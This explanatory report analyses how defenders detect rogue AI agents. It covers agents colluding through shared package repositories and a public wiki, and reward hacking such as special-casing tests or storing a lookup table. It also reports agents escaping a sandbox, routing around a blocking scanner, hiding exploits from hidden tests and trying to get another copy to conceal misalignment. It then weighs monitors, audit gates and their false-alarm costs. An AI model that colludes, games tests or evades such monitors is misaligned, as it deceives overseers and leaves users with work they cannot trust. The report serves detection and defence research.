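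The graph needs nearly complete records. The investigators' earlier set of about 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and with it they remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. If a defender records a random 30% of agents, the chance of having both the writer and a given reader of a message is only

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

or 9%. A sample large enough to estimate how often single agents misbehave can therefore miss most of the links between them.

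The graph wouldn't expose the leaked price list, because the company allows the sales agent to message the press agent. That requires tracking the data itself. The harness attaches a label to the confidential file, and the label spreads to any agent that reads a labelled item and to anything that agent later writes:

| Event | What newly receives the "confidential" label |
|---|---|
| The sales agent reads the price list | The sales agent |
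| It sends a message | The message |
| The press agent reads the message | The press agent |
| The press agent tries to post on the forum | The post, which the harness blocks |

This works even if the agents paraphrase the prices or use a code, because the harness tracks who read what, regardless of the wording. But labels spread too easily. After the sales agent reads one confidential file, everything it writes carries the label, including a harmless note about a meeting, and the press agent can't post anything after reading that note. The company can limit this by starting a fresh session for each job or letting a person clear a particular message. Data tracking also fails if the agents find a channel that the harness doesn't record.

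Shared storage therefore needs its own alarms, and it is efficient to monitor. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 possible pairs, but if they all communicate through one repository, a defender only has to watch that repository. A simple alarm could go off when one agent reads an entry that another agent wrote and that didn't come from an approved package source. Excluding approved sources avoids false alarms, because repositories normally keep a copy of a package that one agent downloads and give it to the next agent that asks.

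In July, even a crude check of the repository's contents might have worked. The part that held the message board contained about 20 million entries, and about 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files. From an initial inspection of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. The repository had already failed once, on 4 July, under a high volume of several kinds of agent activity. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, observes that OpenAI's first usable signs of trouble came from measurements of its infrastructure rather than from the agents' reasoning.

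An agent may leave the first note in a shared service without intending to collude. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes wrote to shared services to store information for themselves or to test the service, and that other agents then found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. An alarm that triggers when an agent reads another agent's note would catch this discovery without treating every stray file as collusion.

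### Experiments on hidden collusion

The agents on OpenAI's board wrote in cramped abbreviations but made little attempt to disguise their messages. Researchers have mostly worried about agents that hide their communication. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) takes the idea of secret collusion from a 2024 paper by Motwani and co-authors. It means agents covertly coordinating to steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight. One method is steganography, which hides a message inside text that looks ordinary.

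Agents must find willing partners before they can collude. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) tested whether they can do so in a public discussion that a monitor is reading. The agents recognised partners through clues in ordinary conversation, sometimes without instructions to signal. Monitors that could read the full conversation missed many of these exchanges. A clue that is enough for a potential partner may be too vague to justify stopping an agent, and a monitor that reacted to every such clue would keep interrupting legitimate teamwork.

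A defender can also measure the damage to the group's task. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents joint problems, such as dividing up software repair tickets or arranging transfers of hospital patients, and measures regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one the agents achieved. If the best division of the tickets is worth 100 points and the agents choose one worth 80, their regret is 20. Two agents quietly keeping the easy tickets for themselves would increase regret, but so would an honest mistake, so *Colosseum* also uses a judge that reads the agents' conversations. Regret can be calculated only when the best possible result is known, which is rare in everyday office work.

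Researchers have also looked for collusion in models' internal activity. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduced NARCBench, a test of whether detectors still work in settings that differ from their training data. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used it to study a set of internal signals called the J-space. In experiments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86% of colluding agents showed signals related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse before they replied. In a card-counting task with hidden messages, the receiving agent's signals contained the secret count, and the researchers could change the agent's count by altering those signals.

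They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion and tested it on four models. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random colluding case a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. On NARCBench's core scenarios, the new detector achieved 85% of the improvement over guessing that detectors trained on labelled examples did. If a trained detector scored 0.90, for example, the new one would score 0.84. In 99% of the runs where it detected collusion, it also separated the colluding pair from the other agents, although it couldn't necessarily tell which group was colluding.

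These are good results for a detector that has never seen a labelled case, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. If a detector checked every pair among 1,200 agents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest pairs, it would raise about 720 false alarms. The detector also needs access to the models' internal activity, which a company that rents a model usually lacks. And it may do worse on agents that start colluding on their own than on agents that researchers told to collude, which is why the paper behind NARCBench recommends testing both.

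### Would separating the agents solve the problem?

An operator could try to prevent collusion by keeping agents apart, since agents can't collude if they can't communicate, and many tasks don't require teamwork. OpenAI took this approach after the attack. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and later removed the package service from that research environment.

The agents in the July evaluation were supposed to be separate, with their own sandboxes and no collaboration tool, but they found each other through a service they needed for their work. Agents had built the first message board in May with a shared credential, without exploiting any security flaw. OpenAI removed it by taking the compromised repository offline on 5 July, but according to Küsters, a model whose training data included the earlier messages rebuilt the board within two days. Wijk and colleagues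 also found smaller channels, including other parts of the repository and outside file-sharing services.

A second case suggests that the package repository was not the only weak point. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by Von Arx and three co-authors on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites, mostly a little-used German-language wiki. The agents had timed research tasks and were apparently allowed to read the internet but not to write to it. Many received questions that others had already answered, so they pooled answers and tried to learn the next questions in advance. After mass coordination began on 16 June, they made around 13,000 edits in a week.

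These agents appear to have been OpenAI's, and were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Many used names referring to OpenAI, and reads from the company's web-fetching tool often followed their edits within minutes. The inference is well supported but unconfirmed, because the researchers couldn't see the agents' reasoning or original instructions. The posts are public, and they show agents sharing answers through a site that wouldn't appear on any list of internal services.

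Separating agents also doesn't prevent parallel behaviour. Twenty copies of a model that independently try the same forbidden website can overload it just as badly as twenty that planned to. Because the copies aren't communicating, there is no channel to close, and their operator would have to correct the model or the task.

Operators should still separate agents that have no reason to cooperate, because separation leaves fewer channels to watch and makes any contact suspicious. They also need to test the separation. One test agent can leave a harmless marked note in every service it can write to, and a second can search for those notes from its own sandbox. Each note the second agent finds reveals a channel that the operator can close or monitor before real agents start work.

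## Why does reward hacking escape checks on single actions?

Separating agents does not stop an agent from cheating alone. Reward hacking, where an agent earns a good score without doing the real task, can leave even less trace than collusion, because the agent may not need to send a message, gain new access or start another process.

### One repair done two ways

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose the faulty date function checks only for divisibility by 4, so it wrongly accepts 1900 as a leap year. The developer has four tests, for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and the function fails only the test for 1900.

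| | Honest run | Cheating run |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Reads the date file and the tests | The same |
| Second action | Edits the date file | The same |
| Third action | Runs the tests | The same |
| Content of the edit | Adds the rule for centuries | Adds a line that answers "no" for 1900 |
| Tests passed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Answer for 2100 | No, which is right | Yes, which is wrong |

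All three actions are on the agent's written list, so a rule that checks single actions permits both runs. A rule that inspected the edit itself would not do much better, because calendar code has real exceptions and a line about one particular year isn't suspicious there. The edit is wrong only because the request was to fix the function for every year.

### Four ways to cheat a test

| Kind | Leap-year example | Can a file rule catch it? |
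|---|---|---|
| Reading the grader's files | The agent opens a hidden file of test years and answers | Yes, if the task never requires that file |
| Altering the grader | It changes the expected answer for 1900 | Yes, if the rule protects the test files |
| Special-casing the tests | It adds the line about 1900 | No, because it may edit the date file |
| Exploiting a scoring error | The scorer counts an unfinished test run as a pass, and the function ends the run early | Usually not, because the change is in permitted code |

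*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses separate detectors for two kinds of reward hacking. The harness flags any run that modified the test files, and a language model checks the final code for hardcoded answers. A run counts as reward hacking if either detector flags it, so altering a test counts even if the agent's solution is correct.

That standard is sensible for an experiment in which the agent has no reason to touch the tests. In everyday repairs, it would cause many false alarms because agents often add tests or correct faulty ones. A developer can instead keep a protected copy of the original tests and run it at the end, which removes most of the benefit of altering them.

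### How much a file rule catches

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested a file rule on 89 programming tasks. In each task, they planted an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and logged every read or write of those files. They varied how much the instructions revealed about the folder. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent read or wrote the planted files.

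| Model | No warning | "Avoid" unintended solutions | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

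Clearer instructions helped four of the five models a great deal. But a developer could write the most specific instructions only by knowing the weakness in advance, and could then remove the folder instead. Roth and colleagues therefore consider the second column the most realistic.

Each flag from the watchers corresponds to a real access, so using it as an alarm requires no judgement about what the agent was thinking. The flags also come early, since half of the first accesses in the runs with the vague warning came within the first quarter of the run.

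Checks that look for a specific forbidden action miss cheating done any other way. Roth and colleagues ran four models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task's specification, and the models special-cased the tests in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. The models could do this without opening a forbidden file, so a monitor on the solution folder would not have raised an alert.

### Runs that passed every test

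Test results alone also don't show how an agent got them. Bühler and colleagues studied this in the 88 task-model pairs whose three runs had all passed. Two of the researchers independently inspected AgentSpy's reports to judge whether the agent did anything unrelated to the task and whether it reached its result without the guidance that developers had supplied. They flagged a pair if at least one of its three runs showed either behavior. When the agent's intent was unclear, they also read the trajectory.

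They flagged 16 pairs for unrelated activity. In 6 of these the agent had read the test files, and in others it had explored the machine or contacted irrelevant online services. They flagged 15 pairs on the second question. In most of these the agent had only ignored some of the guidance, which isn't cheating, but in 2 it had run the benchmark's own solution script.

All the cases of reading tests or reusing the solution came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It read the tests in 22% of its 27 pairs, while the other two models did not do so in any of their 61. An average across the three models would therefore not describe any of them well.

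The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person flagged pairs at random at their usual rate. On the first question, they agreed on 98.9% of pairs. With about 18% of pairs flagged, the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.18^2 + 0.82^2 \approx 0.70$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.96. On the second question, $\kappa$ is 0.92.

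These values show that the labels are consistent, but both assessors had helped develop AgentSpy and worked from the same reports, so they could have made the same mistakes. The true number of cheating cases may also be higher than the count, because system calls show that an agent wrote to a file but not what it wrote. The leap-year shortcut, for example, would have passed this inspection too.

### When cheating decides the measurement

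Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

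| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, but this may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding those runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating counts as success.

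METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

### Withheld tests

The usual remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. If the hidden tests check the years 1800, 2100, 2200 and 2400, the honest leap-year function gets all four right. The cheating one gets only 2400 right, so it scores 25% on the hidden tests despite scoring 100% on the visible ones.

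Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, apply this comparison to 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system's core. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the withheld tests combine them without adding any new requirement. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests passed and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of withheld tests passed, the gap is

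$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the results of the visible test programs, then stored those results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones.

The agent had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The search software around the agent keeps whichever version scores best on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup table. A defender who examined only the agent's actions would miss this part of the failure, because the developer's selection rule discarded the better program.

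However, a large gap doesn't prove cheating. In another task, an agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones, because its separately written features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and found deliberate exploits rare. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. If the leap-year tests had left out the year 2000, an agent that forgot the rule about 400 would have produced the same pattern.

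A small gap doesn't prove honesty either, because withheld tests are also finite. They are useful only while hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A developer can also weaken the tests by repeatedly choosing the version with the best withheld score, which turns that score into a target.

In SpecBench, showing the agent more demanding tests reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 percentage points but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

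### Checking the result by other means

Some checks don't require a list of correct answers. Leap years repeat in a 400-year cycle, so the function should give the same answer for 1900 and 2300. The cheating version returns "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, which exposes the shortcut even if nobody has worked out either answer. Adding a blank line to one of the compiler's visible test programs would expose the lookup table in a similar way, because the input would no longer match an entry. A real compiler should still produce an equivalent program. Such checks are easy to run, but someone has to find a property that the correct result must have, and many tasks have none that simple.

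A person or a language model can also read the code. Zhao and colleagues cite the EvilGenie benchmark, in which language models that judged the code detected reward hacking better than withheld tests did. They also cite TRACE, a collection of 517 trajectories in which GPT-5.2 found only 63% of the hacks. A reviewer who sees the request, the tests and the final code can notice the line about 1900 at once, but a 2,900-line table hidden in a much larger program would take longer to find.

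Counting only successful cheats leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. *HACKTRACE* (2026) therefore trains its detector on attempted shortcuts, whether or not they worked, using 173,561 labelled coding trajectories. The detector uses the coding model's internal states, so it may share the drawbacks of other such detectors, which need access to the model and can transfer badly to new kinds of work.

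### What the model's reasoning reveals

The model's written reasoning might distinguish the two leap-year runs, for example if in one it stated that handling 1900 alone would satisfy the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting it studied, a monitor that read models' reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only their actions and final outputs. Two of OpenAI's large training runs had little overall effect on how informative the reasoning was, though the company couldn't rule out that larger runs would.

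Later results are less encouraging. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with faulty rewards. One reward favoured answers that exceeded the word limit in the request, and another favoured code that passed some tests but not all. On average the models cheated in 87% of test runs, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the writing task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the answers could be three times too long. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

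A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained some clue to the behaviour. Yan and Hewitt therefore tried to change the reasoning. They had a second model use earlier outputs and scores to infer and describe what the reward favoured. They then retrained the original model, including this description in half of its attempts, so that it would learn to mention the true target in its reasoning. The monitor then flagged 85% of the cheating.

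The models still cheated in 79% of runs, so the method makes cheating easier to see but prevents little of it. It also caused more false alarms on models trained with correct rewards. Because the faulty reward applied throughout training, the 18% is more of a warning than an estimate for commercial models, which learn from many different tasks.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning could miss hacks in their code even when nothing in training encouraged concealment. When the researchers used the prompt to forbid hacking, the models hacked later and less often, but their reasoning often hid or disguised the hacks.

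OpenAI has since become more cautious about its own models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it is stronger evidence that Astra can evade monitors than that it tends to do so.

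A written plan to cheat is still strong evidence of cheating, but an agent's innocent account of its work is much weaker evidence that the work was honest.

### Is it rogue if the instructions were unclear?

OpenAI counts reward hacking among misaligned behaviours, but whether a case is rogue depends on what the operator authorised. A line that special-cases 1900 is unauthorised if the developer asked for a function that handles leap years correctly, but it does what they literally asked if the whole request was "make the tests pass". The developer should reject the code in both cases, but only the first gives a good reason to call the agent rogue.

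Roth and colleagues' planted folder shows how easily an agent's permissions can become unclear. The researchers describe the folder's notice as indicating that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they publish only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The watcher correctly recorded the access, but I would call it a wrong guess about permissions, and the agent's report gave the user a chance to correct the mistake.

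The results in the last column are harder to excuse because the models had been told not to read the folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro still touched the planted files in 14 of 86 runs. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but perhaps not running them. Running the solution script plainly defeats the purpose of the ban, even if the wording can be read that way.

In an impossible task, the agent can't satisfy both the specification and the tests. If it special-cases the tests, it has chosen them over the specification without asking. The written list can settle this in advance by requiring the agent to report any contradiction and stop. The list should also state whether the agent may edit tests and whether the specification takes priority over them.

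### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Reward hacking matters more because it can spread beyond test suites. The clearest case is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents that joined were trying to learn how a scorer worked. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour as well as cheating. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card on cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

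These observations show that the behaviours occur in the same model, but not that one causes the other, since both could result from training that strongly rewards finished tasks. Training experiments provide better evidence of a causal link. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and co-authors in which models progressed from simple gaming to more severe forms. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and co-authors, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, whose title describes a broader effect of the same kind. Such experiments make the cause clearer because they deliberately give a model opportunities to cheat and reward it for doing so, but this also makes the setting less typical.

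Other results are evidence against a single general tendency to cheat. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but wrote special cases to pass impossible tests least often. On EvilGenie, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of cases. An agent's record on one kind of reward hacking may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior on another kind, and probably a worse predictor of whether it would tamper with logs.

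A fall in detected cheating can also be hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it, and said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Astra may be behaving better, hiding its violations better, or both. Planted files and withheld tests can help distinguish these possibilities, because neither depends on what the model writes about its own work.

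## What does judging whole runs add, and what does it cost?

A defender can catch some rogue behavior that checks on single actions miss by writing rules that cover several actions or by having a second model read the record. Using a second model costs money, takes time and produces false alarms of its own.

### Sequence rules

A sequence rule fires only when a present action and earlier ones together match a pattern. Suppose a support agent may read customer records and may also upload files to outside sites. It does both every day, so neither action deserves an alarm. A sequence rule could raise one when the agent uploads a file after reading customer records in the same run:

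| Time | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Uploads a file | Reads 300 customer records |
| 09:05 | Reads 300 customer records | Uploads a file |
| Alarm? | No | Yes, at 09:05 |

A single-action rule would give both runs the same verdict. To write the sequence rule down, let $A(a) = 1$ if an action reads customer records and $B(a) = 1$ if it uploads a file, with 0 otherwise. The rule's output at step $j$ is

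$$s_j = B(a_j) \cdot \max_{i<j} A(a_i)$$

which is 1 only if the present action is an upload and at least one earlier action read the records.

The rule doesn't show what was in the file. If the agent in run B uploaded a product manual, the alarm is false. Someone also has to specify the pattern in advance, and the whole pattern has to appear in one record. In the earlier example of the leaked price list, one agent read the list and another posted the comment, so a sequence rule applied to each agent separately would have missed the leak.

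### Rules select, a model judges

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use such rules to decide which actions deserve a closer look. Their system works in four steps:

1. Agents send a record of every event to a separate log, which they can add to but cannot read or change.
2. Before an action runs, a "gate" of cheap, fixed rules checks it. Some rules cover the action alone, and others also cover what came before. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead.
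3. If a rule matches, the action waits while a second model, the auditor, reads the task description, the agent's most recent records and a description of the rule.
4. The auditor calls the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. The system then blocks the action, ends the agent and keeps the explanation as an incident report.

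The gate's rules can be broader than rules that raise alarms directly, because a false match triggers one audit and a short wait without taking up a person's attention.

In one of their examples, a chain of agents handles security reports. A phishing email contains planted instructions that claim to come from a trusted source, and the first agent passes them on. The clearest sign of trouble comes later, when another agent is about to add the sender to a list of approved addresses. Such an edit can be routine, but the gate still selects it, and the auditor can trace it back to the email.

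The auditor reads only a fixed number of recent records, so it doesn't strictly judge the whole run. It always has the task description, which should help when an agent has lost track of its instructions. Detecting slow drift over weeks would still require a baseline. The design also assumes nobody can tamper with the log.

### Tuning the gate

The researchers did not write the final rules by hand. They started with one rule, which sent every action that could change something or send information out to the auditor, and a generic set of instructions for the auditor. In each round, another model studied the harmful runs the system had missed and the harmless ones it had flagged, then proposed new rules and instructions. The system kept a proposal only if it raised

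$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - \lambda \cdot \frac{C}{C_0}$$

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, $C$ is the average number of tokens spent on audits per run, and $C_0$ is that number for the starting version. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1. On the tuning data, the starting version scored 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds the score was

$$0.950 - 0.075 - 0.1 \times \frac{15.7}{34.3} \approx 0.829$$

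$J$ gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of detection. That is reasonable for the tuning data, where half the runs were harmful, but not for a company with 100,000 runs a day, of which ten are rogue. There, raising detection by two points and false alarms by one would improve $J$ if token use stayed the same, but it would add about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch only one more rogue run every five days. A defender who adopts this method should give false alarms a much larger weight.

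### Results on 149 test runs

The main test used OpenAgentSafety, a public set of 356 workplace tasks in a simulated company. Some tasks contain a malicious request, and in others the agent does harm through carelessness. Simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed published runs by four older models (Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor. They kept only the 303 runs where a rule-based checker and a judging model agreed that the run was safe or that the agent had completed an unsafe action. They used about half of these for development and the other 149, from tasks not used for tuning, as the test set.

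| Method | Unsafe runs flagged (of 81) | Safe runs flagged (of 68) | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing. Providers charge different prices for new input, repeated input and output tokens, but the gate used 61% to 71% fewer of each, so the bill should fall by a similar share. The untuned gate triggered nearly three times as many audits as the tuned one but caught about half as many unsafe runs.

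Selecting only clear-cut cases probably makes these results look better than they would in practice. It excludes runs in which an agent attempted something unsafe but didn't complete it, which a defender would want to know about. "Unsafe" also differs slightly from "rogue", since an agent may do harm by following a malicious request from the person in charge of it.

### The ten runs that only full auditing caught

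Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed, while the gate caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten, the gate never sent the decisive action to the auditor:

- one was an upgrade to a software package;
- one was a call from Python code that the gate's keywords didn't cover;
- one was the agent's final report, for which there was no rule;
- two were clicks in a web browser.

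The clicks are the most instructive misses. The benchmark logged the number of the page element the agent clicked, not the text on the button, so no rule could have distinguished "Cancel" from "Delete". Logging the button text would help more here than improving the rules.

In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts or fewer than three suspicious ones. Fewer audits mean fewer chances to reach three. Without the three-suspicions criterion, full auditing would have caught 61.7% of unsafe runs and the tuned gate 63.0%, so full auditing's advantage came largely from adding up mild suspicions. Mild suspicions can also add up in a long harmless run, which could be a serious problem for coding agents that take hundreds of actions.

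The provider's safety filter refused 15 of the gate's 347 audit requests, apparently because the records contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Refusals were the only basis for 14 of the gate's 59 detections, so those 14 had little to do with the auditor's judgement. Ignoring refusals would reduce the gate's detection rate to as little as 55.6%. The filter refused one request involving a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", then accepted it once the researchers removed that word. Blocking an action when the auditor can't examine it is a safe default, but a company whose agents do legitimate security work could see many refusals in harmless runs.

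### More false alarms on other data

The 5.9% false-positive rate is the least reliable figure in the table. It is based on four of 68 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set with 33 safe runs, tuning raised detection from 31.7% to 78.0% but doubled the false-positive rate from 12.1% (four runs) to 24.2% (eight runs).

This is surprising because 32 of the 51 validation tasks had also appeared in the tuning data, performed by different models, which might be expected to help the tuned version. The researchers point to harmless runs that repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. The three-suspicions criterion added two detections and five false alarms on the validation set, compared with eight detections and one false alarm on the test set.

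They also built two small multi-agent systems. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a data store destroyed. In each system, the auditor stopped all ten attacks and flagged none of the ten harmless runs, with or without the gate. The gate saved 82% and 86% of the tokens. But it fired only once in the 20 harmless runs, so the auditor had little chance to raise a false alarm. Harmless runs with legitimate key access or deletion would have been a harder test.

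### Precision when rogue runs are rare

More than half of the test runs were unsafe. With the earlier precision formula and one rogue run in 10,000, a company with 100,000 runs a day would get these results:

| Method | Rogue runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 8 | about 11,800 | 0.07% |
| Tuned gate, test rates | 7 | about 5,900 | 0.12% |
| Tuned gate, validation rates | 8 | about 24,200 | 0.03% |

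At the rates measured in the test, about one alarm in 800 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the gate could flag at most about one harmless run in 13,700, but in the test it flagged one in 17.

If each alarm took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 60 full-time reviewers to find seven rogue runs a day. The system also ends flagged runs automatically, so it would cut off about 5,900 harmless ones a day before anyone looked. Pausing them would be more proportionate. The company could let each user decide whether to continue, but then one in 17 harmless runs would pause for approval, and people soon start approving such requests without reading them.

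It may be more realistic to rank the runs and have people read only as many as they have time for. This depends on a good ranking, and a language model doesn't always provide the best one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that claim success after failing, compared a small statistical detector with language-model judges. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false claims and the strongest judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were still wrong, even though these figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim, and rogue runs are probably much rarer than that.

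### How much should the auditor read?

An auditor that reads more of the record has more evidence, but the cost can grow quickly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost from the tokens a monitor reads and writes, which depend on how much of the record it reads and how often. Consider a run of 100 messages with 500 tokens each:

| What the monitor reads | Total tokens read |
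|---|---|
| Each message once, on its own | 50,000 |
| The whole record so far, after every tenth message | 275,000 |
| The whole record so far, after every message | 2,525,000 |

Reading the full record once at the end also takes only 50,000 tokens, but by then the agent has already acted. Lower prices for repeated text reduce the cost difference between these options but don't eliminate it.

Audits also take time. In the *MCAIR* (2026) tests, calls to a judging model took about one to three seconds on average. At that speed, auditing every action in Zhang and colleagues' test would add roughly 8 to 24 seconds to a run, while using the tuned gate would add roughly 2 to 7 seconds. Both delays are small for a job that takes an hour.

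The user's request is an especially valuable part of the record. For *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) collected 4,897 tool calls from agents doing security testing, where the same scan may be permitted on one server and forbidden on the next. Professional testers labelled 7.7% of the calls as out of scope. Models that judged calls using only a general policy and the proposed call caught almost none of these violations, because the limits on what the agent could do were in the user's request.

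Even with more context, the best judge reached an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of violations caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The human experts agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.78, so part of the gap between the judge and a perfect score comes from uncertainty about what the request allowed. A more precise request would help both people and models judge the run.

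More context can also mislead the auditor. A web page or file the agent opened may contain text written to influence whoever reads the record, and the agent's reasoning may make a bad action look sensible. Caldwell and colleagues therefore tested some versions without the tool outputs or the reasoning. But if the auditor reads no history, an agent can keep submitting variations of a rejected action until one gets through.

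### Monitoring at OpenAI and Snowflake

Some companies already monitor whole trajectories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed a public project's instructions instead. After about an hour, it got around its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. In another run, a scanner blocked one of the model's steps, and the model reached the same result through steps the scanner allowed.

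OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of its examples seems more serious than that, because the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some belonging to other employees. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

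The coding product Codex has an "auto-review" mode that resembles the two-stage design. When the agent requests elevated permissions, a second model reviews the action. OpenAI also reviews records of its own staff's coding agents, which is where the low alert rate quoted earlier came from. Until the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning focused on this kind of use and not on research workloads such as the evaluation in which the attack began.

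Snowflake, a cloud data company, has built a detector in which a small model screens every trajectory and a stronger one examines those that look dangerous. The stronger model is also given context such as the user's role and the authorised scope of the work. In a trial on about 6,000 sessions by security testers, the detector initially found risky activity for every user, but it raised no alerts after accounting for their permission to test.

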